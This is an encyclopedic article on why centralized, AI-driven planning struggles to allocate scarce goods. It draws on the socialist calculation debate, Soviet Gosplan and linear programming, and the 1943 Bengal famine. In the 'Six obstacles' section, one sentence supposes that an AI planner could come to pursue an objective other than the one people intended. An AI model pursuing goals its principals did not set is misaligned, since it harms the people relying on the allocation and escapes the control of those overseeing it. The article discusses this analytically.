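# Limits of centralized AI optimization for allocating scarce goods to people

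## The allocation problem and the debate over central planning

A good is scarce when people would take more of it than there is. Food, donated kidneys, hospital beds and emergency cash are all scarce in some places and at some times. An allocation is a decision about how much of each scarce good goes to each person or organization. Most allocation happens through exchange, in which people sell their work or property and spend the proceeds at prices that sellers accept. Under central planning, one body or system decides the allocation for everyone instead. Wartime ration offices work this way, and so do the registries that rank patients for the next available kidney.

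In the socialist calculation debate, economists spent much of the twentieth century arguing over whether a planner could run a whole economy well. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived that debate. A system that forecasts demand, reads millions of records and solves very large optimization problems resembles the planner that earlier advocates wished they had. But several of the old objections had little to do with calculation, as a small example shows.

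### Two food banks and twenty loads

Two food banks, A and B, must share 10 truckloads of cereal and 10 of potatoes. A load of cereal is worth 5 to A, but a load of potatoes is worth 0 because A already has more potatoes than it can hand out. A load of cereal is worth 4 to B, and a load of potatoes is worth 3. The unit could be hundreds of families helped, though the choice hardly matters. The planner also needs an objective, the quantity it tries to maximize, which here is the total worth of all twenty loads.

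An equal split gives A 25 and B 35, for a total of 60. Sending all the cereal to A and all the potatoes to B gives 80, the highest possible total, because each load goes to the bank that values it most.

From that best split, an eleventh load of cereal would go to A and add 5 to the total, and an eleventh load of potatoes would go to B and add 3. These numbers are shadow prices, which measure how much the planner's objective would rise if one more unit of a good were available. Nobody pays them, but they save the planner a lot of work. If a trucker offers two loads of potatoes for one of cereal, the planner can compare the 6 gained from the potatoes with the 5 lost from the cereal and accept, without recalculating the whole plan.

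All of this assumed that the planner knew the four values. Suppose it has only a survey with the averages, 4.5 for cereal and 1.5 for potatoes. A load of cereal then scores 4.5 and a load of potatoes 1.5 wherever they go, so every possible split totals 60. The gain of 20 is still possible, but the planner can't find it from these averages, even with a faster computer.

The planner could ask the banks what each good is worth to them. If B says cereal is worth 6 to it when the true value is 4, B outranks A on both goods and receives everything. The planner then records a total value of 90, but the real total is 70. The lie raises B's own total from 30 to 70.

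Prices are another way to allocate the food. The warehouse could give each bank 100 tokens that can be spent only on these loads. At 10 tokens a load for either good, both banks want only cereal, and together they try to buy 20 loads when there are 10. The warehouse therefore raises the cereal price and lowers the potato price. Prices of 12 and 8 go too far, because B then prefers potatoes and tries to buy 12.5 loads. Everything sells at about 11.4 for cereal and 8.6 for potatoes. A spends all its tokens on 8.75 loads of cereal, and B buys the remaining 1.25 and all the potatoes. Neither bank had to report anything, and the total is 78.75, a little short of 80 because A's 100 tokens buy fewer than ten loads.

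| How the loads are divided | Worth to A | Worth to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Highest total | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| B exaggerates its need for cereal | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 100 tokens each | 43.75 | 35 | 78.75 |

The middle columns matter as much as the last one, because the split with the highest total leaves B with 30, less than it would get from an equal division. To make the worse-off bank do as well as possible, a planner would send A about 7.8 loads of cereal and give B everything else, for 38.9 each and a total of 77.8. Changing the objective also changes the shadow prices, to roughly 2.2 and 1.7, but calculation cannot determine which objective is right.

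### Mises and the price of machines

The debate proper began in Vienna after the First World War. Socialists had come to power, and the economist and philosopher Otto Neurath, who had run a central planning office in Munich, was arguing for an economy without money that kept its accounts in physical quantities. Ludwig von Mises wrote his reply while working as an economist at the Austrian Chamber of Commerce, according to Boettke, Candela and Truitt's *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2024), a history that firmly favors the market.

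In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), Mises conceded that an attentive planner could learn what consumer goods are worth to people by watching them trade. Even if the state owned every factory and handed out coupons for beer, cinema seats and tobacco, he wrote, people would still trade with one another. A beer drinker would swap his soft drinks for a teetotaler's beer. If people trade one cigar for five cigarettes, an office that counts a cigar as three cigarettes will shortchange everyone who gets cigarettes.

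Mises's argument was mainly about capital goods, the machines, mines and half-finished materials used to make other things. Under full socialism the state owns all of them and nobody trades them, so they have no prices. Boettke and colleagues illustrate the problem with a railway. Platinum may be the better metal for rails, but using it would be absurd because demand for it in other industries is so high. An engineer cannot find that out by testing rails. Mises's own example was the choice between damming a river for electricity and extending a coal mine, where costs run back through long chains of intermediate products. Without prices, he argued, no planner can add up those costs, and "rational" production loses its meaning.

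Mises granted, for the sake of argument, that the planner could mean well and know every available technique. His argument depends on the premise that comparable values for capital goods can come only from exchange between owners, and his critics attacked that premise directly.

Mises's argument is also limited to problems involving capital goods. It applies when a planner must choose between another refrigerated truck and a bigger warehouse, but not when the planner only has to hand out a warehouse full of donated cereal. Mises called the choice of how to divide consumer goods among people, whether by need, by merit or in equal parts, "of more or less secondary importance."

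### Barone, Lange and Lerner: a planner who sets prices

The Italian economist Enrico Barone had offered a possible answer to Mises in 1908, before Mises wrote his essay. Barone described a collectivist economy as a system of simultaneous equations, one for each good, with the prices as unknowns. The two food banks need only two equations. The prices must add up to 20, because there are 200 tokens to spend on ten loads of each good, and they must be in the ratio 4 to 3, because that is how B values cereal relative to potatoes. The solution is 11.4 for cereal and 8.6 for potatoes, and finding it takes no market. A larger system would give values for machines and ore in the same way, so Mises was wrong if he meant that such values could not exist in principle without private owners. But a real economy would need thousands of equations or more, and Barone himself thought that in practice nobody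 could work out the solution in advance. Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins, both at the London School of Economics, made the same argument in the 1930s.

Oskar Lange, a Polish economist then teaching in the United States, proposed a way to avoid solving the equations. In the scheme in Lange (1936), *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, the state owns the factories, but people still choose what to buy and where to work. A Central Planning Board sets prices for materials and machines. Factory managers must take those prices as given, use the cheapest combination of inputs, and expand output until marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, equals the price. The Board raises the price of whatever runs short and lowers the price of whatever piles up until supply matches demand, as the warehouse did with its tokens. Lange thought such an economy would outperform capitalism because it could share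 income more equally and plan investment over a longer horizon. He also proposed, with some mischief, that the Board put up a statue of Mises in its great hall to thank him for forcing socialists to face the problem.

Lange's scheme assumes that repeated price adjustments converge, that conditions stay stable long enough for them to do so, and that managers follow the rules even when no one is monitoring them.

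Abba Lerner (1937) simplified the idea further in *Statics and Dynamics in Socialist Economics*. He complained that his fellow socialists kept trying to imitate a perfectly competitive market when they could aim directly at what made it attractive. An economy should make a good only if people value it more than what they must give up for it, and Lerner argued that setting price equal to marginal cost achieves this. His example was the British railways, which ran trains with empty seats. Once a train is running, another passenger costs almost nothing, so the fare should drop until the seats fill or the fare reaches zero. Adding a train or building a new line is a separate decision with its own cost. A railway that follows the rule may lose money, but Lerner accepted this because a socialist state does not need each enterprise to break even.

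The rule depends on buyers ignoring how their own purchases affect the price, which is reasonable for shoppers in a city but not for two food banks. Suppose the warehouse divides each good in proportion to the tokens the banks bid on it. B is the only bidder for potatoes, so it can bid one token on them, take all ten loads, and bid its other 99 tokens on cereal. The total falls to about 75, and B gets two thirds of it. Markets for scarce goods with only a few large buyers need rules against this kind of bidding.

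Lerner also addressed Hayek's puzzle about a machine that only one industry can use and nobody will ever replace. Running it harder wears it out sooner, a cost that no market prices. Lerner answered that the cost is the future output given up, and that a private owner who sets a hire charge has to guess at it too. The remaining question is whether the state or the private owner guesses better, and there, he wrote, "we leave pure economic theory." A planner with better forecasts could change the outcome of that comparison.

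In a footnote, he also sets aside "such sociological questions as incentive," on the ground that a comparison of two economic systems should take both in their theoretical form. E. F. M. Durbin, the British socialist whose scheme Lerner was correcting, took a similar position. Boettke and colleagues found the line "No truck with incentive talk" in his lecture notes. Leaving out incentives suited a debate about accounting, but anyone running the scheme would have to deal with them, and Hayek criticized the omission in 1940. Jacek Kochanowicz, a Warsaw economist, summarizes the criticism in a 1990 introduction to Mises's essay. To stop the heads of enterprises from cheating, the Board would have to check their calculations and compare the results with those of production methods they had not tried, which would take an army of inspectors.

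### Hayek and scattered knowledge

Five years later, Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that finding the best allocation would be a matter of pure logic if one mind held all the relevant facts. No mind ever does, because the facts are spread among millions of people, incomplete and often contradictory. A committee of experts can collect the scientific ones, but many others concern particular places and moments. A shipper makes a living by filling vessels that would otherwise sail half empty, and somebody in a factory knows of an idle machine or of surplus stock that could cover a missed delivery. The knowledge problem is that the knowledge a good allocation requires is scattered in this way and is partly tacit, meaning that its holder uses it but cannot easily put it into words or data. For example, a warehouse foreman may be able to tell at a glance which crates of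 lettuce will last until Friday.

Hayek argued that much of what people know is lost when they report it to a central planner. Statistics must combine things that differ in place, quality and other particulars, and those differences may determine the right decision. The planner with the average of 4.5 for cereal has lost such details. Delay makes the problem worse, since Hayek held that economic problems arise only because conditions change. A plan that could run undisturbed for years would be much easier to draw up.

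Hayek argued that prices let people respond to facts they don't know. If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price of tin rises and its users economize. Some switch to substitutes, which grow scarcer in turn, and the adjustment spreads through thousands of firms, though perhaps only a handful know the cause. He claimed only that people move in the right direction, not that the result is perfect.

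Hayek also saw that even a single mind with all the data would not rework the whole plan for every small change. It would assign each resource a number reflecting its importance to everything else, and consult those numbers instead. These are effectively shadow prices, so Hayek and Lange agreed that they were needed, but disagreed about where they could come from. The economist Joseph Schumpeter had suggested that when consumers value final goods, they automatically value the machines used to make them as well. Hayek answered that this follows only for someone who also knows all the conditions of supply, which nobody does.

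At first sight, this argument counts less against Lange's Board than Hayek's admirers sometimes suppose. Like the warehouse with the tokens, a Board that watches shortages does not need to know anyone's private valuations, because buyers act on what they know and the stocks change in response. Hayek himself allowed that trial and error could come near the right prices if conditions stayed roughly constant. His better objections are about detail and speed. The Board sets one price for "cereal," although loads differ in age, packaging and distance from the people who want them, and it sets that price at intervals while conditions keep changing. Managers also have no list of costs to match to the price. They find the cheapest method by trying things, and they try harder when their own money depends on it.

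Lange promised to reply to Hayek's 1940 attack that autumn but did not do so for a quarter of a century. Kowalik (1987), in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society*, suggests that Lange's views were shifting toward a mixed economy of public and private firms. In 1945 Lange told his publisher that the old essay was too far from his current views to be worth revising. In his reply, *The Computer and the Market* (1967), he dismissed the difficulty of solving thousands of equations. "So what's the trouble?" he asked, saying that an electronic computer would solve them in under a second. He argued that the market was itself a computer, but an old and slow one that overshoots, sets off business cycles and makes some people poorer on the way to the right price. He granted that some economic processes might be too complex for any machine, and that shops should keep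 selling consumer goods as usual.

The 1967 proposal to plan by computer answers Hayek's objection of the 1930s, and every later advance in computing has strengthened that answer. In 1945, however, Hayek asked how a planner would get the necessary knowledge. A computer can solve the two equations for the food banks almost instantly, but somebody must first enter the ratio of 4 to 3, which a planner who has only averages does not know. Lange's clumsy scheme of 1936 was the better response to this problem because it drew on what buyers knew without asking them for it, whereas the 1967 computer must be given the data.

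How hard it is to deliver the data depends on which version of Hayek's argument one accepts. In the mild version, the facts exist but are hard to collect and quickly go out of date. Scanners, sensors and software that reads free text make collection easier, so this objection weakens as machines improve. Boettke and colleagues defend a stricter version. On their reading, the relevant knowledge is created only while people trade, when somebody with something to lose decides what a thing is worth, so there is nothing to collect outside that setting. That may well be true of entrepreneurs working out what a new product could cost. It seems too strong for a food bank that is out of cereal, since the shortage exists whether or not anyone bids.

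In his tin example, Hayek also wrote of tin being "more profitably employed elsewhere" and of a "more urgent need" as though they were the same thing. They often are among manufacturers, but not among hungry people, because a person without money has no effect on the price of bread.

By about 1950 most economists thought Lange and Lerner had won the debate, partly because Soviet output figures looked impressive. Opinion later shifted, and in 1990, as communism was collapsing, the American socialist Robert Heilbroner wrote in *The New Yorker*, "It turns out, of course, that Mises was right." Neither the apparent Soviet success nor the collapse is strong evidence about Lange's scheme, because Soviet planners ordered quantities instead of searching for prices that would balance supply and demand. Since 2010 several scholars have revived the debate, some of them considering the role of computers.

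### Six obstacles

The example and the debate show six things that can keep a central planner from allocating goods well. Better software clearly eases one of them, computation. Evidence on whether it eases the other five has to come from the record of actual planners, including Soviet ministries, food charities, retailers and transplant registries.

Barone saw computation as the obstacle. Even a planner with every figure it needs could not find the best allocation before the figures changed, because there are too many goods and recipients.

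Knowledge is Hayek's. The planner has the computing power and lacks the facts, like the one that scored every split at 60.

Lerner set incentives aside in the footnote. People and officials gain by misreporting their needs or capacities to whoever allocates, as B did when it reported a 4 as a 6. More data does not solve this problem if it comes from the people who have a motive to distort it.

Entitlements received the least attention of the six, since Mises thought the basis of distribution secondary and Lerner assigned it to "another department" of the socialist state. A person's entitlement is the set of goods they can lawfully obtain by using what they own, their labor, exchange and public transfers. The Indian economist Amartya Sen based his account of famine on entitlements, because people can starve while food is available if they have no claim on it. If A has 20 tokens instead of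 100 and B still has 100, A gets fewer than three loads of cereal, though cereal is still worth more to A than to B. With no tokens, A gets nothing, even though the warehouse holds as much cereal as before.

Even a planner that optimizes well can fail if its objective is wrong. When truckloads are divided between two food banks, for example, the allocation with the highest total benefit can differ from the one that is best for the worse-off bank. The objective may also omit things that people care about. Mises noted that the accounts of a planned waterworks leave out the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil. With an AI planner, this is a problem of alignment, which is how well the system's goals match the intentions of the people it acts for. Alignment can fail because people specified the wrong objective or because the system came to pursue a different one.

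A decision-maker is legitimate when the people it affects have reason to accept its authority and can contest it. Suppose the planner knows all four values, nobody lies, and the planner sends the cereal to A and the potatoes to B. B is five points worse off than under an equal split, and its directors may still want to know who decided that total value should determine the allocation and where they can appeal.

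## Soviet planning: computation, false reports and incentives

The Soviet Union planned its industry centrally from the end of the 1920s until 1991. Gosplan, the State Planning Committee, told factories what to make and what materials they would receive.

### Balancing by hand

Gosplan's main tool was the material balance, a sheet for a single good that listed its sources (production, imports, stocks) on one side and its planned uses on the other. The encyclopedia entry *Material Balances* describes a yearly cycle in which planners sorted goods by priority and sent factories preliminary targets, called control figures. The factories replied with the inputs they would need, and Gosplan then tried to make the two sides of every sheet match.

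In 1973 Gosplan drew up balances for 1,943 items covering 70% of industrial production, according to P2P Foundation's *Material Balance Planning in the Central Planning System of the Soviet Union*. Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017), a history blog, puts the number of actual products in the millions, counting each type of ball bearing, cloth design and size of brown shoe separately. If there were about ten million, a typical item on Gosplan's list stood for thousands of different products. Supply and demand for ball bearings could therefore balance by total weight even if a tractor plant could not get the size it needed.

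Correcting one sheet also upset others. Suppose a ton of steel takes half a ton of coal, and a ton of coal takes 0.2 tons of steel for rails and machinery. The plan is to leave 40 tons of coal and 100 tons of steel for everyone other than the mines and steelworks. If the planner orders only those amounts, the steelworks will need 50 more tons of coal and the mines 8 more tons of steel. The planner raises the orders to 90 tons of coal and 108 of steel, but the larger orders need more inputs too. The next round gives 94 and 118, and further rounds approach 100 and 120. A planner who stops at 90 and 108 leaves everyone else with 36 tons of coal and 90 of steel, 10% less of each than planned.

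Gosplan's staff had thousands of sheets and a yearly deadline, so they could complete only a few such rounds. They closed the remaining gaps by cutting deliveries to low-priority users, often the makers of consumer goods, or by telling factories to use less material per ton of output.

Households felt the shortfall in the shops. The state paid wages and sold consumer goods at fixed prices, so when a price was too low, people had to queue. Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, a theoretical paper on why market economies persist, calculates the wait as the gap between the market-clearing price and the official price, divided by the value of an hour to the buyer. If the market-clearing price of sausage is 5 rubles, the shop charges 2 and an hour is worth 1 ruble, the wait is three hours. Nobody gains from the time spent waiting, so it is wasted. Ova also calls queues regressive, which is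 less convincing, since people who earn little per hour lose the least income by waiting.

### Two better methods

The Russian-born American economist Wassily Leontief found a way to replace the rounds of correction with one equation:

x = Ax + d

Here x is the list of total outputs, d is the list of amounts that final users should get, and A is a table of how much of each good it takes to make one unit of every other. For coal and steel, this means:

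coal = 0.5 × steel + 40

steel = 0.2 × coal + 100

Substituting the second line into the first gives coal = 0.1 × coal + 90, so coal is 100 and steel is 120. For any number of goods, the solution is x = (I − A)⁻¹d, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. This equals the infinite sum d + Ad + A²d + …, in which each term covers the inputs needed to make the term before it. Gosplan's hand corrections amounted to the first few terms. Fernández Salguero (2026) notes in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* that the sum converges if the spectral radius of A, a measure of how much more input each round of inputs requires, is below one. For coal and steel it is about 0.32, so every two rounds cut the remaining error tenfold.

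The equation makes a plan consistent but cannot make it good, because it allows only one recipe for each product and takes the final amounts as given. In 1939 the Leningrad mathematician Leonid Kantorovich published a method for choosing among recipes, which economists now call linear programming. It finds the plan that maximizes a total within fixed limits, if inputs and outputs rise in proportion.

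For example, a workshop might make crates, each from one box and one lid. In an hour, its new machine can make 6 lids or 3 boxes, and its old machine can make 2 lids or 2 boxes. Each runs for 100 hours. If each machine makes its own matching boxes and lids, the new one completes 200 crates and the old one 100, for a total of 300. Under the best plan, the old machine makes only boxes, while the new one spends about 56 hours on lids and the rest on boxes, which gives 333 crates in the same hours.

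The calculation also yields shadow prices, which measure the extra output from one more hour on each machine. An hour is worth 2 crates on the new machine and 1.33 on the old one, and at those values 100 hours on each again come to 333 crates. *Mathematics and Economics of Leonid Kantorovich* (2011) treats this link between the best plan and the best prices as the core of his economic discovery. Kantorovich's method lets a planner without a market put comparable values on machines, which Mises had said was impossible, as long as the planner already knows the plan's recipes, limits and objective.

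Soviet planners made little use of linear programming. The American mathematician George Dantzig, who developed it independently in the 1940s, wrote that Kantorovich's early work stayed unknown for nearly two decades, in the Soviet Union as well as abroad. *L.V.Kantorovich and Linear Programming* (2007) describes failed attempts to bring the methods into factories and attributes the failures to a command system incapable of accepting any innovation. That claim is too sweeping, since the same system launched Sputnik. Official economic doctrine was one narrower obstacle, because it traced all value to labor, while Kantorovich's prices gave machines and land a value of their own.

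### Glushkov's network and Chile's Cybersyn

In 1962 the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to plan the Soviet economy. Reynolds (2017), in *The Soviet web*, describes a plan for some 20,000 mainframes at major production sites, hundreds of regional centers and a hub in Moscow, to be built over 30 years and run by 300,000 operators. Electronic receipts would replace cash. The need seemed urgent because about 3 million officials were tracking the economy's paperwork by 1960 and, according to one forecast, the job would require the whole working population within 20 years.

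Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer, had earlier suggested that military computer centers could handle economic data in peacetime. The plan failed when the military refused to mix the two functions, according to Gerovitch in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*.

Glushkov presented his own plan to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, on October 1, 1970. The two leaders whose support he expected, Leonid Brezhnev and Aleksei Kosygin, were away. Finance Minister Vasily Garbuzov pushed through a counterproposal to give factories computers that would not be linked to one another.

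Writers disagree about why the Politburo refused to connect the computers. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* says the leadership was put off by the cost, which it puts at over a trillion dollars in today's money. Reynolds gives 20 billion rubles, so the cost is uncertain. The historian Benjamin Peters blames unregulated competition among self-interested institutions. The decision fits Peters's explanation better, because the Politburo was willing to pay for the computers but refused the connections, which would have let ministries see each other's figures.

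Apart from the problems of money and rivalry, the Soviet Union lacked the computers for the network. It had about 5,500 in January 1970, roughly a quarter of what the network needed. According to *The Soviet InterNyet*, an essay published by CIRSD, a Belgrade think tank, Glushkov wanted to use computer models to make state plans faster, not to replace them with market prices. The network would have carried the same factory reports as the paper system.

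Chile built and ran a much smaller system, Project Cybersyn, which Salvador Allende's socialist government began in 1971 with the British management theorist Stafford Beer. Factories sent production figures to Santiago by telex, software flagged unusual readings, and a problem went up to the next level only if the people below had not fixed it. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the telex lines to track shortages and direct the trucks still running. The coup of 1973 ended the project. Cybersyn needed little computing because it looked for unusual readings and left most decisions with the people already making them, so its short life is weak evidence about whether a full central plan could work.

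### How far computation was the limit

Computation severely limited Soviet planning in 1960. The first Soviet input-output table, from that year, distinguished 157 products, too few for planners to work out what any factory should do.

The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell argued in the early 1990s that computation no longer limited planning. Solving x = Ax + d by the textbook method takes about n³ steps for n products. For ten million products, that would have taken a mid-1980s supercomputer 1.5 million years. Twenty rounds of successive correction cut the time to about three years. Most entries in the input table A are zero, because each product uses few of the others directly. If a typical product has a hundred direct inputs and the computer skips the zeros, the twenty rounds take 17 minutes.

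Cockshott and Cottrell wanted planners to value goods by the hours of labor needed to make them, including the labor in their inputs, which takes the same kind of calculation. They conceded to Mises that planners could not know in advance how consumers would respond to different prices, and proposed letting consumers' choices guide the production of consumer goods. Their claim that planning is computable therefore concerns the production side. Dapprich and Greenwood (2024), in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, list them among several writers who base their case for planning on information technology.

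They were right on the narrow point about balancing. Fernández Salguero's program ran ninety rounds on an artificial economy of 2,600 sectors in 8 milliseconds. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (Samothrakis, 2020) found it trivial to plan for 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods on ordinary hardware.

Choosing the best plan is harder than balancing one, but computers can now do it at a much larger scale than before. The older methods for linear programs become slow and need a lot of memory on very large problems. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) explains that newer solvers build on a simpler procedure that suits graphics processors (GPUs). The procedure keeps a trial plan and a trial price for each limit. It raises the price of whatever the plan overuses, shifts the plan toward what is cheap at those prices, and repeats.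 Lange's Board would have followed much the same procedure with real factories.

Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026), in *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, spread this procedure over many machines. They solved a program with 1.185 billion variables in about ten minutes on eight GPUs. An earlier run by another team on conventional processors took 21 hours. The largest program Deza and colleagues solved had 13.6 billion variables and took 32 minutes on 76 GPUs.

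That record problem was artificial, and each variable appeared in only about three constraints. Size is a poor guide to difficulty. A heat-source problem with 31.6 million variables, less than 1/400 as many, took eight hours on eight older GPUs, and the solver failed on a harder version of the same size.

Ova estimates a much longer time, about six days for ten billion variables on a machine that does 10¹⁸ operations a second. The estimate uses the best known theoretical bound, under which the work grows as the number of variables to the power 2.37. That gives about 5 × 10²³ steps, or 500,000 seconds. An older bound, with a power of 3.5, would give three billion years. Six days is a cautious figure for a plan without whole-unit choices, because the bound covers the worst case, whereas Deza and colleagues exploited the empty parts of the table and accepted errors of about one part in a million.

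A detailed national plan covering ten million goods in 100 regions over 52 weeks would have 52 billion variables, about four times as many as the largest problem solved so far. That gap may well close soon. Planning for surprises is harder, because ten disruptions that may or may not happen create 1,024 possible futures, each needing its own plan.

Another difficulty is that some things, such as blast furnaces, have to be built whole. Linear programming works because any blend of two workable plans is also workable, so a solver can improve a plan in small steps. A blend that calls for half a blast furnace is not workable. With 100 sites where a plant could either be built or not, there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and no known method is sure to find the best one quickly in every case.

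Increasing returns, meaning that a unit gets cheaper as output grows, cause similar trouble. Suppose a plant costs 60 to open and 1 for each ton it makes, and the country needs 100 tons. One plant can make them for 160, while two plants would cost 220. Moving production from one plant to the other saves nothing until the second plant closes, which saves 60. A solver that looks for savings in small steps therefore gets no indication that it should continue. Prices don't help much either, because at a price of 1 a ton even the single plant runs at a loss, like Lerner's railway.

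This objection to planning is weaker than it sounds, because planners can accept a plan that is close to the best, and solvers often find one. Ova also points out that markets, too, reach only a workable approximation. A planner's approximation should be compared with that.

### What the factories reported

The 17-minute calculation needs about a billion figures for how much of each input goes into each product. In the Soviet Union, those figures came from factories, whose managers had reasons to misreport them. P2P Foundation's *Soviet Central Planning* describes managers who hid capacity to get easier targets and inflated their input requests to be sure of getting enough.

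The coal and steel example shows how a false report distorts a plan even when the computer solves it perfectly. If the steelworks claims to need 0.6 tons of coal per ton of steel when it really needs 0.5, the equation gives 113.6 tons of coal and 122.7 of steel. Every balance matches, but the steelworks receives 12 tons more coal than it uses, and the mines have dug the extra coal for its stockpile.

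Some of this hoarding was a sensible precaution against deliveries that might not come. Factories even made critical components themselves, at higher cost, to avoid depending on the plan. Faster computation would have helped, because a balanced plan would have led to fewer missed deliveries and given honest managers less reason to stockpile. It would also have allowed more precise targets. In a popular anecdote, a nail factory with a target in pieces made tiny nails, and one with a target in tons made enormous ones. A computer could set a target for every size of nail, but it probably could not set one for how easily the nails bend.

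Hidden capacity is a harder problem because of the ratchet effect, in which this year's success raises next year's target. Suppose a factory can make 120 tons in a good year and 110 in a bad one, when supplies arrive late. The manager earns a bonus of 10 for meeting the target, plus 1 for each ton above it, and nothing for missing it. The first target is 100, and any output above the target becomes the next year's target. A manager who doesn't hide capacity makes as much as possible, while a cautious one beats the target by 2 tons a year.

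| Year | Most the factory can make | Open manager: target, output | Bonus | Cautious manager: target, output | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 100, 120 | 30 | 100, 102 | 12 |
| 2 | 110 | 120, 110 | 0 | 102, 104 | 12 |
| 3 | 120 | 120, 120 | 10 | 104, 106 | 12 |
| 4 | 110 | 120, 110 | 0 | 106, 108 | 12 |
| 5 | 120 | 120, 120 | 10 | 108, 110 | 12 |
| Total | 580 | 580 | 50 | 530 | 60 |

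The cautious manager earns more by producing 50 tons less than the factory could. The planner sees a factory that improves steadily and never misses a target, and uses its low figures in the next plan. More frequent planning could make this worse. If targets changed every month, a manager who revealed spare capacity would get the extra bonus for one month instead of a year.

Better checking might deter some of the lying. Fernández Salguero simulated 1,500 recipients who could exaggerate their needs, with a penalty for reports that strayed too far from an independent audit. Exaggerating left them worse off on average. The simulation favors the planner, though, because all the recipients exaggerate at once. Each share depends on a report's size relative to the average, so much of the exaggeration cancels out, and the simulation doesn't test what happens when one recipient exaggerates alone.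 The audit also gives the planner a fair estimate of true need from the start. A real planner could get such an estimate for coal by weighing the stockpile. Capacity that a manager never uses is much harder to measure, although a comparison with similar factories would give some clue.

### Soft budgets

The Hungarian economist János Kornai identified another problem, which he called the soft budget constraint. A firm has a hard budget if overspending can force it to close. Under socialism the state usually rescued an enterprise that ran out of money, with a subsidy, a cheap loan or a tax break. Managers who expected a rescue had little reason to hold down costs or ask for fewer materials, and their demand for inputs had no natural limit. Ova states the general rule that producers make less effort when a rescue is more likely.

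Rescues can happen even when the planner calculates perfectly. Suppose a ministry approves a plant that should cost 100 and be worth 120. After spending the 100, the manager reports that finishing will take another 90. The ministry would never have approved the plant at a total cost of 190, but the 100 is already spent, and paying 90 for something worth 120 is the right choice. The manager could foresee this, and so had a strong incentive to give a low estimate at the start.

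A faster computer would reach the same answer sooner, but managers would still count on a rescue. To prevent this, the ministry would have to commit itself to abandoning half-built plants that were worth finishing, and managers would have to believe that it would do so. Market economies have a similar problem with banks that governments consider too big to fail.

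## The Bengal famine of 1943 and Sen's theory of entitlements

A planner with honest figures and a fast computer could still leave people hungry, because the food in a country does not belong to everyone who needs it. Amartya Sen built his theory of entitlements around the Bengal famine of 1943, when fishermen, barbers and farm laborers starved while other people went on buying rice. Bengal, then a province of British-ruled India, had no central plan for food when the famine began. The official inquiry put the number of deaths at about 1.5 million. Sen (1981) applied the inquiry's method in *Poverty and Famines* and got about 3 million.

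### War, weather and the price of rice

Japanese forces took Rangoon in March 1942 and cut off Bengal's rice imports from Burma. The imports were a small part of the province's food, according to the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda's *Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency* (2010). In case Japan invaded, officials also removed rice from coastal districts and requisitioned or destroyed boats that could carry ten or more passengers, so that its army could not use them. Fishermen and boatmen lost their livelihoods, and moving food around a province full of rivers became more expensive.

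The government paid for much of its war spending by printing money. Soldiers, builders and factory workers had more to spend on rice, while most farm laborers did not, and Sen described the result as a "boom famine." Then, on October 16, 1942, a cyclone hit the western coast, and a fungus disease spread through the rice fields. The winter crop, which normally supplied almost three quarters of the year's rice, was 17% below the average of the previous four years, according to official figures. The authorities did not disclose the extent of the cyclone damage until January, in case the news helped the Japanese.

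A maund of rice (82 pounds) sold for about 7 rupees in Calcutta in December 1941. The price reached 13 or 14 rupees a year later, 21 in March 1943 and 37 in August. The government then set a maximum price, and much of the trade moved to the black market. In Dacca that autumn, a maund reportedly sold for 105 rupees.

Rice was much cheaper elsewhere in India, but from 1942 the provinces restricted exports to one another. In early June 1943 a maund of rice cost about 30 rupees in one Bengal market, 18 in neighboring Bihar and 6 in Sind, in the far west. Under a plan drawn up in Delhi, Bengal should have received 370,000 tons in the year from December 1942, but it got 44,000 in the first seven months.

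The government did protect Calcutta, where workers produced more than half of India's war goods. By the end of 1942, employers and public bodies had guaranteed food to more than a million workers and their dependants. To supply the city, officials first tried to buy rice in the countryside at controlled prices. When that failed, they began buying at market prices in March 1943, and rural prices shot up. Starving villagers walked to Calcutta, where the rice had gone. By October, at least 100,000 of them were on its streets, and relief organizations collected 3,363 bodies that month.

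Leo Amery, the British minister responsible for India, asked the war cabinet for grain on July 31. The cabinet offered 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley and, as a token, no more than 50,000 tons of Australian wheat, to be held in Ceylon until it gave instructions. On September 24 it decided that it could not spare ships before the next Indian harvest. More grain from other provinces and a very good winter crop ended the worst of the starvation, but cholera, malaria and smallpox kept killing weakened people, and deaths peaked in December.

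### What a day's work bought

Sen wanted to know why some people starved and their neighbors did not. He took the wages of unskilled men for each month from the log books of a farm and a dairy in the western district of Birbhum, and compared them with the local price of rice. The last column of the table shows how much rice a day's wage could buy, based on his figures.

| Month | Rice (rupees per seer, about 2 pounds) | Daily wage (rupees) | Rice for a day's wage (pounds) |
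|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 5.4 |
| November 1942 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 2.1 |
| January 1943 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| March 1943 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 2.4 |
| May 1943 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 1.3 |
| August 1943 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 1.7 |
| January 1944 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 3.5 |

Wages rose by about a third between December 1941 and May 1943, but the price of rice rose more than fivefold. Farm laborers also earned much of their year's income at planting and harvest, and their money wages in December 1942 and January 1943 did not allow for the tripling of the rice price by May. These records come from one locality, though the inquiry's cruder figures for the whole province show a similar collapse in wages relative to the price of rice.

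By the summer of 1943, a barber could get less than a fifth as much rice for a haircut as in December 1941, and a milk seller less than a quarter as much for the same quantity of milk. This was partly because hungry people stopped paying for haircuts and milk, so when one group fell into poverty, the people who had been selling to it became poorer too.

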